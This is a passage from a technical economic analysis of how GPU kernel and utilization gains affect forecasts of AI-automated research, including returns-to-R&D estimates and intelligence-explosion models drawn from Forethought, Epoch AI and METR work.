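The gain from AI labor is also 9.5% if AI does all the research. If AI supplies only half of the effective labor, total labor rises by 10% and software progress by 4.9%, because a kernel doesn't make human researchers faster. Tadepalli separately models two effects of better technology, which gets more research work out of each unit of compute and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. A serving kernel has only the first effect, because it doesn't let AI do tasks it couldn't do before.

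Once AI does all the research, the experiment and labour gains together make software progress 20% faster (1.2^0.5 × 1.2^0.5 = 1.2). Giving the developer 20% more chips for every use would have the same effect, and comparing the two cases is a useful check on any model.

With Forethought's median of λ = 0.6, each of the two gains falls to 5.6%, for a combined 11.6%. Whether to apply λ depends on whether the developer uses the kernels to run 20% more experiments at once or to finish each one in 17% less time. Under Forethought's simpler formula for the initial speed-up, where λ applies only to the number of researchers, the experiment gain stays at 9.5%. AI researchers who think 20% faster also add 9.5%, while 20% more copies of them add 5.6%.

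Shorter experiments reduce a delay that adding researchers can't remove. Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that even an unlimited number of excellent researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish, and that some discoveries have to come one after another.

The weight of experiment compute is uncertain. Ho and Whitfill estimate it from spending. If a company buys the mix of inputs that gives it the most research for its money, the percentage gain in research from 1% more of an input equals that input's share of the budget. They guess that compute takes 59–75% of research spending and use 67%, which gives a weight of 0.67. Interviews suggest a much lower figure. According to Forethought, AI researchers interviewed for AI 2027 thought they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. That implies a weight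 of log 0.6 ÷ log 0.1, or 0.22.

| Basis for the exponent on experiment compute | Exponent | Effect of 20% more experiment compute |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews for AI 2027 | 0.22 | 4% faster software progress |
| α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 | 0.30 | 6% faster |
| α = 0.5, λ = 1 | 0.50 | 9.5% faster |
| Ho and Whitfill's budget share, λ = 1 | 0.67 | 13% faster |

The spending method also works with three inputs, as in Cunningham and colleagues' *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which treats experiment compute and compute for running AI researchers separately. Suppose a developer spends 60% of its research budget on experiments, 10% on running AI researchers and 30% on human staff. With λ = 1, the kernels speed up software progress by 11.6% through experiments and by 1.8% through AI researchers. The total is 13.6% instead of 20%, because the kernels don't speed up the human staff's work.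 The real shares are unknown. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what laboratories spend on running AI for research.

### When faster experiments overtake faster training

The training gain is larger at first, but the experiment gain grows. If effective compute grows 10× a year and half of that progress comes from software, as Forethought assumes, software improves by the square root of 10, or 3.16×, a year. If software progress is 9.5% faster, software is 1.12× better after one year than it would have been. The difference reaches 1.2×, the size of the training gain, after 1.7 years.

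This calculation ignores β, the growing difficulty of finding improvements, which shrinks the developer's extra speed as its lead grows. The table assumes that, without the kernels, software would have grown at a steady 3.16× a year because the developer keeps adding staff and chips. It shows only the experiment gain, with α = 0.5.

| λ | β | Initial speedup | Time to match the training gain | Largest lead in software |
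|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9.5% | 1.7 years | Unlimited |
| 0.6 | 0 | 5.6% | 2.8 years | Unlimited |
| 1 | 0.25 | 9.5% | 2.3 years | 1.44× |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 5.6% | 6.1 years | 1.24× |

The largest lead is 1.2^((1−α)λ/β). If β is larger than (1−α)λ, the experiment gain never catches up with the training gain. With the values in the last row, it only just catches up, and many other things will have changed after six years. If better software also adds AI labour, the lead feeds back into research and can grow further.

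With Forethought's median initial speedup of 8× from full automation, the 1.7-year wait in the first row would shrink to 2.5 months. The training gain would also save less time, because software progress alone, with hardware fixed, would add 20% to effective compute in about a week.

Besides being a product, a better model can help with research, which these comparisons leave out. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks. They estimate that the score rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of e, so a 20% increase adds about 1.2 points. Using engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, they calculate that each point has recently raised research productivity by about 9%. The 20% increase in training compute would then also make research about 11% more productive, slightly more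 than the 9.5% from faster experiments. The 9% is probably too high, because it relies on a fourfold speedup that Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely overstated. The developer also gets this benefit only after training the better model and putting it to work.

### If labor cannot replace experiments

The formula L^α × C^(1−α) has no ceiling. With enough labor, research can become arbitrarily fast on the same chips. Many economists' estimates from other industries suggest a tighter limit, and so researchers often use a formula with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), as the AI Futures Model does for experiment throughput:

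R = [α × L^ρ + (1−α) × C^ρ]^(1/ρ)

As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes L^α × C^(1−α). A negative ρ again means that labor and compute are poor substitutes, so R has a ceiling when C is fixed. Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), which is below 1 when ρ is negative.

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett use this idea to argue against a software-only explosion. They cite an elasticity of 0.7 between labor and capital in US manufacturing, which corresponds to ρ of about −0.4. With so little substitution, they argue, an explosion would end before software had become ten times as efficient. They also note that experiment compute and AI software efficiency have both grown 3–4× a year, faster than in other areas of software. This suggests that experiments matter, but they acknowledge that it can't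 show whether more researchers could replace experiments. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* also names experiment compute and real-world data as the main bottlenecks.

For kernels, ρ determines which gain is worth more. Suppose labor and compute both start at 1 with equal weight, and AI then raises labor 100-fold while compute stays the same. The table, which uses λ = 1, shows how much faster research becomes and how much a further 20% of either input adds.

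| ρ | Research speed with 100× labor | Ceiling | 20% more experiment compute | 20% more labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 35× | None | +1% | +19% |
| 0 | 10× | None | +9.5% | +9.5% |
| −0.2 | 6.0× | 32× | +14% | +5% |
| −0.4 | 3.9× | 5.7× | +17% | +2% |

In the last row, 100^(−0.4) is 0.158, and the average of 0.158 and 1 is 0.579. Raising that to the power −2.5 gives 3.9. With C = 1.2, the average falls to 0.544 and the result rises by 17% to 4.6. A kernel that speeds up experiments is therefore worth about seven times as much as one that makes AI researchers 20% cheaper. As labor keeps growing, the gain from faster experiments approaches the full 20% and the gain from cheaper labor approaches zero.

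A kernel that speeds up experiments by 20% also raises the ceiling by 20%. But utilization can only roughly double in a given number format, so better kernels could raise a ceiling of 5.7× to at most about 11×.

Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) responds to the bottleneck argument. The manufacturing estimates come from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varied by only about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Those estimates measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. ρ is also closer to 0 in estimates over longer periods, perhaps because companies learn to use a new mix of inputs, and fast-thinking AI might reorganize its research in days or weeks.

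Davidson also finds the ceilings implausibly low, because abundant labor could design better experiments, run them at smaller scale, stop unpromising ones early and optimize every part of the software. Davidson's best guess for ρ is therefore between −0.2 and 0. In that range, limited compute has little effect on the early stages of an explosion but may stop the later ones. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware.

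Some of Davidson's examples are systems optimization. A modeler counts the same work twice if they pick a high ρ because AI can make experiments run faster and also multiply experiment compute by a kernel gain. If kernel gains have their own factor, ρ should describe how well labor replaces experiments at a given speed.

### Experiments near the size of the final run

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They examined how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The companies shifted strongly toward compute, which gives an elasticity of 2.58, or ρ = 0.61. This estimate corresponds to the top row of the table, where labor easily replaces compute and faster experiments hardly matter.

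The result reverses if research depends on experiments near the size of the largest models. Whitfill and Wu count these as

number of near-frontier experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute

where x is larger if researchers can learn from smaller runs. As models grow, each near-frontier experiment costs more. The estimated elasticity becomes −0.10, which the CES formula doesn't allow but which is statistically indistinguishable from 0. At 0, more labor would produce no progress at all without more of these experiments.

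Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms don't raise the number of near-frontier experiments a developer can run, because they improve training and research compute in proportion. The same applies to kernels that speed up both. If every chip does 20% more useful work and the developer makes its final run 20% larger, that number doesn't change. If the developer keeps the final run at its old size, it can run 20% more near-frontier experiments, but it gives up the better model. A kernel that speeds up only the final run can reduce the number. If the developer uses it to train with 20% more compute, its research compute covers 17% fewer runs of the new size.

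Neither estimate is conclusive. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. A different way of calculating compute prices lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, below the dividing line at 1.

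Davidson doubts that near-frontier experiments are essential. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer of these experiments than it could a decade ago, yet algorithmic progress apparently has not slowed. But the growth in chips does not show that ordinary experiments easily replace labor, because researchers may have needed the extra compute to keep up with larger models.

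Experiments inside companies could provide better evidence. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper option, a survey asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. If a new kernel reached one research team months before another, comparing the two teams would provide similar evidence without anyone buying chips.

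### Moving chips between uses

A developer can use an efficiency gain in one activity to free compute for another. For example, if final training becomes faster, the developer can train the same model in less time and use the freed chips for experiments. How much this helps depends on how the chips were originally divided between final training and experiments.

Epoch AI compared reports of OpenAI's total compute spending in 2024 with the likely cost of training the models it released, and estimated that final training runs took only about 10% of research and development compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest of this compute includes testing ideas, generating synthetic data and training models that the companies never release.

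With a split of 10% and 90%, a 20% gain has very different effects in the two uses:

- If only final runs gain, the developer can train the same model with 8.3% of the chips. Moving the other 1.7% to research raises research compute by 1.9%, and software progress by 0.9% with α = 0.5 and λ = 1.
- If only research gains, the developer can do the same research with 75% of the chips. Moving the other 15% to the final run makes it 2.5 times as large, which is worth almost five months of progress at 10× a year.

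A developer would probably not move all the freed chips, since a much larger final run also means that near-frontier experiments require more compute. If the developer already divides its chips well between research and final runs, an extra chip is about equally valuable in either. The value of a small efficiency gain is then roughly proportional to the number of chips it frees. A kernel for research would therefore be worth nine times as much as an equally effective one for final runs, because it would free nine times as many chips.

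A modeler can count the chips freed by optimization only once, so one who moves them from the final run to experiments has to leave the final run's compute unchanged.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of research compute going to internal coding inference (running AI that writes code for OpenAI's researchers) grew 100-fold in six months. Since no share can exceed 100%, it was at most 1% at the start. Reducing the compute needed for AI labour could therefore have had little effect on OpenAI's research in early 2026, but it matters more now. OpenAI cautions that such figures measure adoption rather than research progress.

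Developers also can't freely reassign chips between uses in the short run. A final training run may need thousands of closely connected chips for weeks, while small experiments can use whatever chips are left over. A developer may also use chips freed by optimization to serve paying customers, in which case the efficiency gain helps research only through the extra revenue.

### Gains that reach only some workloads

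Few real optimizations speed up every chip equally, although the calculations so far have assumed a uniform 20% gain. FP8, for example, sped up training by 25% for Llama 3 but by only about 5% for the much smaller nanochat. Suppose a developer's final runs gain 25% and its experiments, which use small models, gain 5%. With α = 0.5 and λ = 1, the faster experiments speed up software progress by 2.5%. Applying the 25% gain to the experiments as well would give 11.8%, almost five times as much.

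Experiments often run at a different utilization from final runs, and almost all published utilization figures are for final runs. Researchers keep changing the architecture during experiments, so a kernel written for one design may not run on the next. There is also less money to save by tuning an experiment. A 1% saving is worth $1 million on a $100 million final run but $100 on a $10,000 experiment, which is less than the cost of an hour or two of an engineer's time.

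Automation could change this. If AI can write a good kernel for a few dollars, tuning small experiments becomes worthwhile, and these experiments may have more room to improve because nobody has tuned them. An AI that is good at writing new kernels might then raise U_exp by more than U_train. It would still have to find and test each kernel quickly, since waiting a day for a kernel would take longer than running a one-hour experiment without it.

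OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that kernels GPT-5.6 rewrote, together with its broader kernel improvements, cut the cost of serving OpenAI's models by 20%. The same chips can therefore do 1.25 times as much serving work (1 ÷ 0.8). If OpenAI's internal AI researchers run on the same software, AI labour also rises by 25%. The 20% saving doesn't imply any gain in training.

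OpenAI also raised the efficiency of text generation by more than 15% by improving speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. This doesn't help pretraining, where the complete text is already available, but it could help reinforcement learning, where a model generates text and learns from its own attempts. Even within serving, OpenAI found that the best settings depend heavily on the length of prompts and answers and on how many requests the chips process together. Settings tuned for customers' short chats may be poor for an automated researcher that works through long code files.

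### Choosing where to apply the factor

The right treatment follows from the programs that became faster. In the table, "own factor" means a speedup measured on that workload.

| Optimization | Final training run | Experiments | AI labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel tuned for one large run | Own factor | None, unless experiments use the same shapes and chips | None |
| Compiler or kernel library for all training code | Own factor | Own factor, often different | None, unless serving uses it too |
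| Serving kernel or speculative decoding | Only for text generated in training | Only for experiments that generate text | Own factor |
| 20% more useful work from every chip | 1.2× | 1.2× | 1.2× |

The efficiency factor for the final training run may be enough to forecast the next model's capability on a fixed schedule. Forecasts of research speed depend more on the factors for experiments and AI labor. Applying the full factor to several uses is correct only if each gained that much. In that case it isn't double counting, because the chips do more work in every use.

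Adding a kernel gain to the software level S understates its effect. In Forethought's equations, AI labor grows with S but experiment compute stays fixed, so adding a 20% kernel gain to S does not increase experiment compute. The equations also treat the gain as a 20% algorithmic improvement, which makes later improvements harder to find, although a faster matrix multiplication doesn't make better learning methods harder to find. With the median parameters, software would grow only 0.9% faster (1.2^(0.3−0.25) ≈ 1.009). Applying the 20% gain separately to experiments and AI labor instead makes software grow 11.6% faster.

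## How does the accounting change estimates of the feedback parameter?

Takeoff models depend heavily on the returns to software R&D, r, which determines whether progress speeds up or fades once AI does the research. The usual estimate of r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research input. Utilization can be counted in the numerator, the denominator, both or neither. This choice can change r by half if utilization grows quickly, but it has little effect at the slow growth of recent years.

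### What r measures

Eth and Davidson of Forethought explain r with a toy model in which AI researchers write papers. Writing enough papers doubles the AI's efficiency, so the same chips can run twice as many researchers. The model starts with one researcher, who writes a paper a month, and the first doubling takes two papers. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fades. If each needs only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and progress accelerates. Progress fades when this factor is above two and accelerates when it is below two.

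r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. It is 1 ÷ log₂ 3, or 0.63, in the fading case and 1 ÷ log₂ 1.5, or 1.7, in the accelerating case.

The same number follows from the equation that most takeoff models share:

growth rate of S = a × R^λ ÷ S^β

If software grows at a steady rate, the left side is constant, so R^λ and S^β must grow equally fast. Writing g for a growth rate in natural logarithms, this means λ × g_R = β × g_S, and therefore

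r = λ ÷ β = g_S ÷ g_R

This version of r assumes that all research input grows. If the number of chips for experiments is fixed, only labor grows. Doubling the software then doubles AI labor but raises research input by a factor of just 2^α, where α is the weight of labor. The condition for acceleration becomes

r_cog = λα ÷ β = α × r > 1

The median of 1.2 in Forethought's simulation is a value of r_cog, where "cog" stands for cognitive labor. With α = 0.5, this median corresponds to an r of 2.4.

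We can estimate the ratio of λ to β from steady growth, but not λ or β separately. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) finds that US research input and productivity rose so closely together that 67 years of data are about as useful as three for estimating the separate exponents. This is a problem for studying utilization, because the size of a one-time gain from better kernels depends on λ alone.

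### The published estimates

Most published values of r for AI software go back to Erdil and colleagues. They combined efficiency trends from other studies with a count of research effort, and fitted the equation above with a random term added.

| Field | Growth in efficiency | Period | Fitted r (90% interval) | r from dividing growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Doubles every 9 months | 2012–2022 | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) | 1.5 |
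| Reinforcement learning | Doubles every 11 months | 2015–2019 | 1.6 (0.5–3.7) | 1.7 |
| Logic solvers (SAT) | Doubles every 2 years | 1997–2018 | 3.5 (1.3–6.9) | 4.2 |
| Linear programming | Doubles every 6.3 years | 1998–2018 | 1.1 (0.2–3.1) | 1.5 |
| Chess (Stockfish) | 55% a year | 2013–2024 | 0.8 (standard error 0.15) | 2.4 |

For every field except chess, the input is the number of people who published papers on the subject, and the output is a single average trend. The trend for logic solvers is especially rough because it combines a statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

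Chess has far better data, with 255 measurements of the program's strength, but its input is the number of test games run each day, which is closer to experiment compute than to labor. The estimate also depends heavily on the method. Dividing the growth rates gives almost three times the fitted value, because this shortcut assumes steady growth and growth was not steady.

The estimates for these fields also differ in whether they count faster code. Erdil and Besiroglu's computer vision trend excludes utilization by design. The reinforcement learning trend measures how much experience a program needs, so it excludes both utilization and the number of operations per step. In chess, Erdil and colleagues convert playing strength into the speedup that would have produced it, so a version of Stockfish that runs the same search faster counts as better software. The chess estimate of r is therefore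 for A × U, while the computer vision estimate is for A.

Later authors mostly reuse these results. *GATE* takes an r of 1.25 from them. Eth and Davidson start from the same table and add a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The efficiency of these algorithms improved by 28% a year while programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7%, which gives an r of 4. After allowing for post-training and new capabilities, they guess that r is between 1 and 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware.

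Davidson and Houlden, also of Forethought, begin with the 1.4 for computer vision and adjust it step by step:

1. They double it to 2.8, because better training efficiency also makes AI more capable.
2. Post-training raises it to 4.
3. Fixed experiment compute lowers it to 3.
4. The fixed scale of hardware lowers it to 1.7, since researchers can no longer pick the easy improvements at each new scale.
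5. Returns that worsen as software approaches its limits lower it to 1.2.

Their range runs from 0.4 to 3.6, which puts the chance of acceleration at about 60%. None of the steps concerns faster execution.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI. They calculate that at such values, AI progress would speed up tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation if there were no other bottlenecks. The calculation assumes that experiment compute doesn't hold research back. If α is 0.33, as Ho and Whitfill's own analysis of research budgets implies, r_cog is only 0.4 to 0.6.

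Chan and colleagues also define software advances to include more efficient training and inference on existing hardware, which covers kernels. But at least the computer vision estimate is based on a trend in training compute, which leaves out gains from better kernels.

### Four ways to place utilization

Suppose that each year algorithmic efficiency grows 3×, or 1.10 in natural logarithms, while a developer's staff doubles and its experiment chips triple. With α = 0.5, research input grows by 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.5 × 1.10, or 0.90. Utilization in both training and experiments grows by 0.30, the rate in Epoch AI's old model.

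If utilization counts as software, output grows by 1.10 + 0.30, or 1.40. If it counts as research input, it raises experiment compute, which has a weight of one half, so research input grows by 0.90 + 0.15, or 1.05. The last column repeats the calculation with utilization growth of 0.02, which is closer to observed growth since 2022.

| Where utilization counts | Calculation | r | r_cog (α = 0.5) | r if U grows by 0.02 |
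|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.10 ÷ 0.90 | 1.22 | 0.61 | 1.22 |
| Output only | 1.40 ÷ 0.90 | 1.56 | 0.78 | 1.24 |
| Input only | 1.10 ÷ 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.52 | 1.21 |
| Both | 1.40 ÷ 1.05 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1.23 |

With fast utilization growth, the highest r is about 1.5 times the lowest. With slow growth, it is only 3% higher, a difference far smaller than the error in any of the growth rates. Switching from r to r_cog moves every estimate in the table from above 1 to below 1, so the weight given to labor matters more here than where utilization is counted.

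The effects of leaving utilization out of both growth rates don't cancel. Some of the algorithmic progress behind the 1.22 estimate came from faster experiments but is attributed to staff and chips. Adding utilization to both rates raises r only if r starts below 1 ÷ (1 − α), which is 2 here, so it would lower the r of 3.5 for logic solvers.

The right value of r depends on the model that will use it. An r of 1.05 describes how algorithms respond to the research actually done, so it suits a model that tracks utilization separately and caps it. An r of 1.56 describes everything a developer gets out of a chip. It summarizes such a period fairly but is a poor basis for a forecast, because growth of 0.30 a year takes utilization from 40% to 100% in three years. An r of 1.33 suits a model in which better kernels also increase experiment compute as the simulation runs. If the model holds experiment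 compute fixed, that part of the feedback disappears.

### What this does to two forecasts

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* divides a software growth rate of 3× a year by an equal growth rate of research input, which gives an r of 1. The software rate is based on counts of operations and the growth of experiment compute on the number of chips, so neither includes utilization. The paper then multiplies r by how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency and by how much research productivity rises with capability. If the product exceeds 1, AI progress sustains its own acceleration. With r at 1, that would require each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. The paper roughly estimates the actual effect at 9%.

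Adding utilization growth of 0.30 to the output would raise r to 1.27 and lower the required effect to 12%, still above 9%. With utilization growth of 0.02, the required effect would stay at 15%.

The same paper also contains a measure of software progress that includes faster execution. It defines algorithmic efficiency by training compute, but its example is the roughly 700-fold fall in GPT-2's training time since 2019. That fall averages 0.94 a year in natural logarithms, and dividing by the same growth of research input gives an r of 0.85. METR's figure for operations alone on this task, 1.6–1.7× a year, gives an r of 0.43–0.48. Measuring time instead of operations therefore nearly doubles r in this case, although better data may explain part of the gap.

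Forethought's median is similarly sensitive. A doubling time of 9 months is a growth rate of 0.92 a year. Adding 0.30 for utilization and repeating all of Davidson and Houlden's adjustments would raise their median from 1.2 to 1.6, and the chance of acceleration from about 60% to about 70%. But adding utilization would be a mistake, because their simulation would then project its past growth over a further 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of progress.

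### Counting the people who write kernels

The labor counted as input should also match the output being measured. If an estimate counts systems engineers as research input but leaves faster execution out of the output, their work on speed appears to produce nothing, and r is too low as a measure of returns to all software work.

The same estimate may be sound as a measure of returns to algorithmic research alone. The value of r depends only on growth rates, so including systems engineers changes nothing if they always make up 30% of the staff, but it introduces an error if their share changes. Suppose a developer's staff grows from 100 to 400 in two years, while the share working on algorithms falls from 80% to 60%. The number of algorithm researchers then triples, from 80 to 240, while the total staff quadruples. With the growth rates from the table, r is 1.22 if we count everyone and 1.33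 if we count only algorithm researchers.

This could happen as clusters grow, because developers need engineers just to keep utilization steady. Their work doesn't appear in A, or in A × U if utilization stays flat. With fixed hardware, much of that work would no longer be necessary. If 30% of a developer's researchers worked only on keeping utilization steady and all of them moved to algorithms, the algorithm workforce would grow by 43%. With Forethought's median parameters, progress would be about 11% faster (1.43^0.3). This one-time gain would leave r unchanged.

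Existing estimates vary in how well their inputs match their outputs. Erdil and colleagues count authors, which probably excludes most people who write GPU libraries. This fits their output measure, which excludes those people's work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses the growth of total staff at leading labs, 2–3× a year, as its input and bases its output on operations. The paper acknowledges that total staff is not the same as research staff.

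Data can cause the opposite error. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, according to Epoch AI, and one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion. If the output includes better data but the input omits the people who produce it, the estimate of r is too high when their number grows faster than the number of research staff.

### The speedrun as a test

The NanoGPT speedrun avoids the mismatch between input and output because the same contestants do both algorithmic and systems work, and the running times reflect both.

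METR estimates β from the labor needed for each 1% gain, which stayed steady. Improvements get harder by a factor of 2^β each time software efficiency doubles, so if the labor needed didn't rise while the speed doubled, β must be close to zero, which would make r extremely large.

A small error in the labor estimates would greatly change the result. One contributor recalled spending about 500 hours thinking and talking about ideas, which METR's estimates for individual records don't include. METR's total for the whole contest is about 1,650 hours. If the labor actually needed for a 1% gain rose by half while speed doubled, β would be 0.58 and r would be 1.7, assuming λ = 1. If the labor needed doubled, r would be 1.

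METR's cumulative figures suggest a much lower r. The first records took about $50,000 worth of labor, and the total had reached $250,000 by April 2026. The later work cut training time by 57%, making the program 2.3 times as fast. Speed therefore doubled 1.2 times while cumulative effort doubled 2.3 times, which gives an r of about 0.5.

But the early contestants borrowed most of their ideas, so $50,000 leaves out the research behind them. If that research had cost another $500,000, the later work would have raised cumulative effort by only 36%, and r would be 2.7. The uncounted research affects r far more than utilization does, since faster execution contributed only about 1.1× to the speedrun on balance.

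### A bounded gain and the threshold for acceleration

Better kernels can make AI research faster, but a rise in utilization that ends at a ceiling can't turn fading progress into lasting acceleration.

Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. AI labor is then proportional to A × U, and experiment compute to U. If utilization is the same for both uses, research input is proportional to

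(A × U)^α × U^(1−α) = U × A^α

and the growth rate of A is proportional to

U^λ × A^(λα − β)

Acceleration depends on whether the exponent of A is positive, and utilization, U, doesn't appear in that exponent. If utilization rises by a factor of u and then stays there, research becomes u^λ times as fast from then on, but r_cog doesn't change.

A laboratory at 40% utilization can raise its throughput by at most a factor of 2.5 without changing its number format. With λ = 0.6, that would make research at most 2.5^0.6 = 1.73 times as fast. At the practical ceiling of 80–85% utilization, research would be 1.5–1.6 times as fast. The table shows how long successive doublings of algorithmic efficiency take if the first would take one month at 40% utilization.

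| r_cog | Utilization | 1st doubling (months) | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40% | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.17 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 1.2 | 40% | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 1.2 | 100% | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

Full utilization makes every doubling of algorithmic efficiency faster, but each one still takes 5% longer than the last when r_cog is 0.8, and 3% less time when it is 1.2. The gain can still be valuable, because with r_cog at 0.8, progress would slow to its original pace only after about 11 doublings, when algorithms had become roughly 1,500 times as efficient.

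While utilization is rising, progress can look as if it has crossed the threshold. If a developer with the growth rates used earlier doubled its utilization in one year, the logarithm of A × U would rise by 1.79, which gives an r of 2.0. If utilization then stopped rising, r would fall to 1.22 the following year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls such episodes growth spurts and gives kernel efficiency as an example.

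The paper also predicts that AI will help most where results are easy to check, such as in making inference more efficient. Kernels are easy to check because a program can test their speed and output. AI's first large contributions may therefore come in an area with little room left for improvement, and extrapolating from them would overstate r.

Davidson and Houlden's Forethought model illustrates how little room utilization has to improve. In the model, r_cog falls by an equal amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the ceiling. If the model is applied to utilization alone, an r_cog of 1.2 at 40% utilization would drop below 1 at about 47% and reach zero at 100%, after only 1.3 doublings.

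### Can systems work escape its ceiling?

Three replies to the ceiling argument deserve weight, although none shows that systems work could keep improving without limit.

New number formats raise the ceiling because chips can run them faster. The B300's 4-bit peak is six times its BF16 peak, so a developer at 40% utilization in BF16 would have a factor of 15 left instead of 2.5. In practice, NVIDIA's 4-bit training ran only 1.59 times as fast as BF16. Even the full factor of 15 is only 1.2 orders of magnitude, compared with Forethought's 6 to 16 for software as a whole. Formats can't keep shrinking, because two bits can represent only four values. With hardware fixed, developers are also limited to formats that their chips already run fast.

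Developers can also redesign models for the chip. An AI might find an architecture that needs 10% more operations but raises utilization from 40% to 60%, which would make training 1.36 times as fast. A search that counted only operations would reject that design, so this reply is a good reason to let research improve A × U in a model. But U can't exceed 100%, and any gain beyond that has to come from needing fewer operations, which is already part of A.

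The most important reply is that faster kernels make new algorithms usable, just as FlashAttention made longer texts practical to process. Many ideas may look bad today only because nobody has written a fast kernel for them. If AI could write one for every idea, researchers could test a wider range of algorithms, and A would grow faster.

Whether this moves the threshold depends on how long the effect lasts. If easier kernel development opens up a fixed stock of neglected ideas, the gain is large but temporary. Easier kernel development would change r only if it made each later doubling of algorithmic efficiency easier to find than it would otherwise have been, which means a lower β. For example, with λα = 0.3, a fall in β from 0.33 to 0.27 would raise r_cog from 0.9 to 1.1. No published estimate tests for this effect. The effect would appear as faster growth in A, so a modeler who also added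 it to U would count it twice.

### Larger sources of error

The rate of software progress is a much bigger source of uncertainty than how utilization is counted. Epoch AI notes that some estimates of r assume software progress of 3× a year, while its own best guess, including post-training, is about 10×. It expects using the higher rate to raise r several-fold, but the ratio of the growth rates (ln 10 ÷ ln 3) gives a factor of 2.1, assuming the same growth in research input. Epoch AI also cautions that progress may have been slower before the recent rise of post-training, in which case the 10× shouldn't be divided by research growth from earlier years.

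The correction would change the conclusion of *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. At 10× a year, r would be 2.1 instead of 1, and acceleration would be self-sustaining if each point of capability raised research productivity by 7%. The paper's estimate is 9%, which would be enough.

Dependence on scale has the opposite effect. If much of the measured progress comes from using more training compute, that part would stop if hardware were fixed, and more research effort could not replace it. Epoch AI notes that existing models of a software-driven explosion leave this out. On balance, the evidence it reviewed made it consider such an explosion less likely, but it doesn't rule one out.

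The size of this effect depends on Gundlach and colleagues' experiments with small models, in which scale-independent gains were only about 0.09 a year.

The table applies the different assumptions to the same research input growth of 0.90.

| Assumption about output | r |
|---|---|
| 3× a year, with any placement of U growing by 0.02 | 1.21–1.24 |
| 3× a year, with any placement of U growing by 0.30 | 1.05–1.56 |
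| 10× a year, without U | 2.56 |
| Epoch AI's 80% interval of 2× to 50× a year, without U | 0.77–4.35 |
| Only gains that don't depend on scale, without U | 0.10 |
| The same gains, with U growing by 0.30 in the output | 0.43 |

Utilization matters most in the last two rows, where it raises r more than fourfold, although r stays below 1.

### What data would separate these effects?

Public data aren't enough to distinguish most of these cases. For each large training run, AI developers would need to publish the number of operations the model required, the chip-hours, the number format and the share of time lost to failures. Anyone could then calculate A and U separately. The same figures for experiments would be even more useful, because almost nothing is public about how efficiently developers use chips in experiments.

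*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks companies for separate counts of researchers and engineers, and for how they split research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring companies to report such spending shares, the pace of algorithmic progress and the share of research contributions that AI produces.

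Researchers can measure the growth of research input by subtracting the growth of input prices from the growth of total spending. This measure of input excludes utilization if compute is priced per chip-hour, adjusted for peak speed, and includes it if compute is priced per operation performed. The paper suggests that companies publish their own price index, but the index would be ambiguous unless they also said which of these prices they used.

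Controlled comparisons could separate the causes of past progress. A developer could run an old and a new training method, each with old and new systems code, on the same chips and record the time and operations needed to reach a fixed capability. Changing only the method would show the gain from algorithms, and changing only the code would show the gain from faster execution. If the new code helps the new method more than it helps the old method, part of the progress came from kernels that made the new method practical.

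Repeating the comparison at several model sizes would show how much of the gain depends on scale. Epoch AI likewise recommends experimenting with larger models than before and measuring post-training progress separately.
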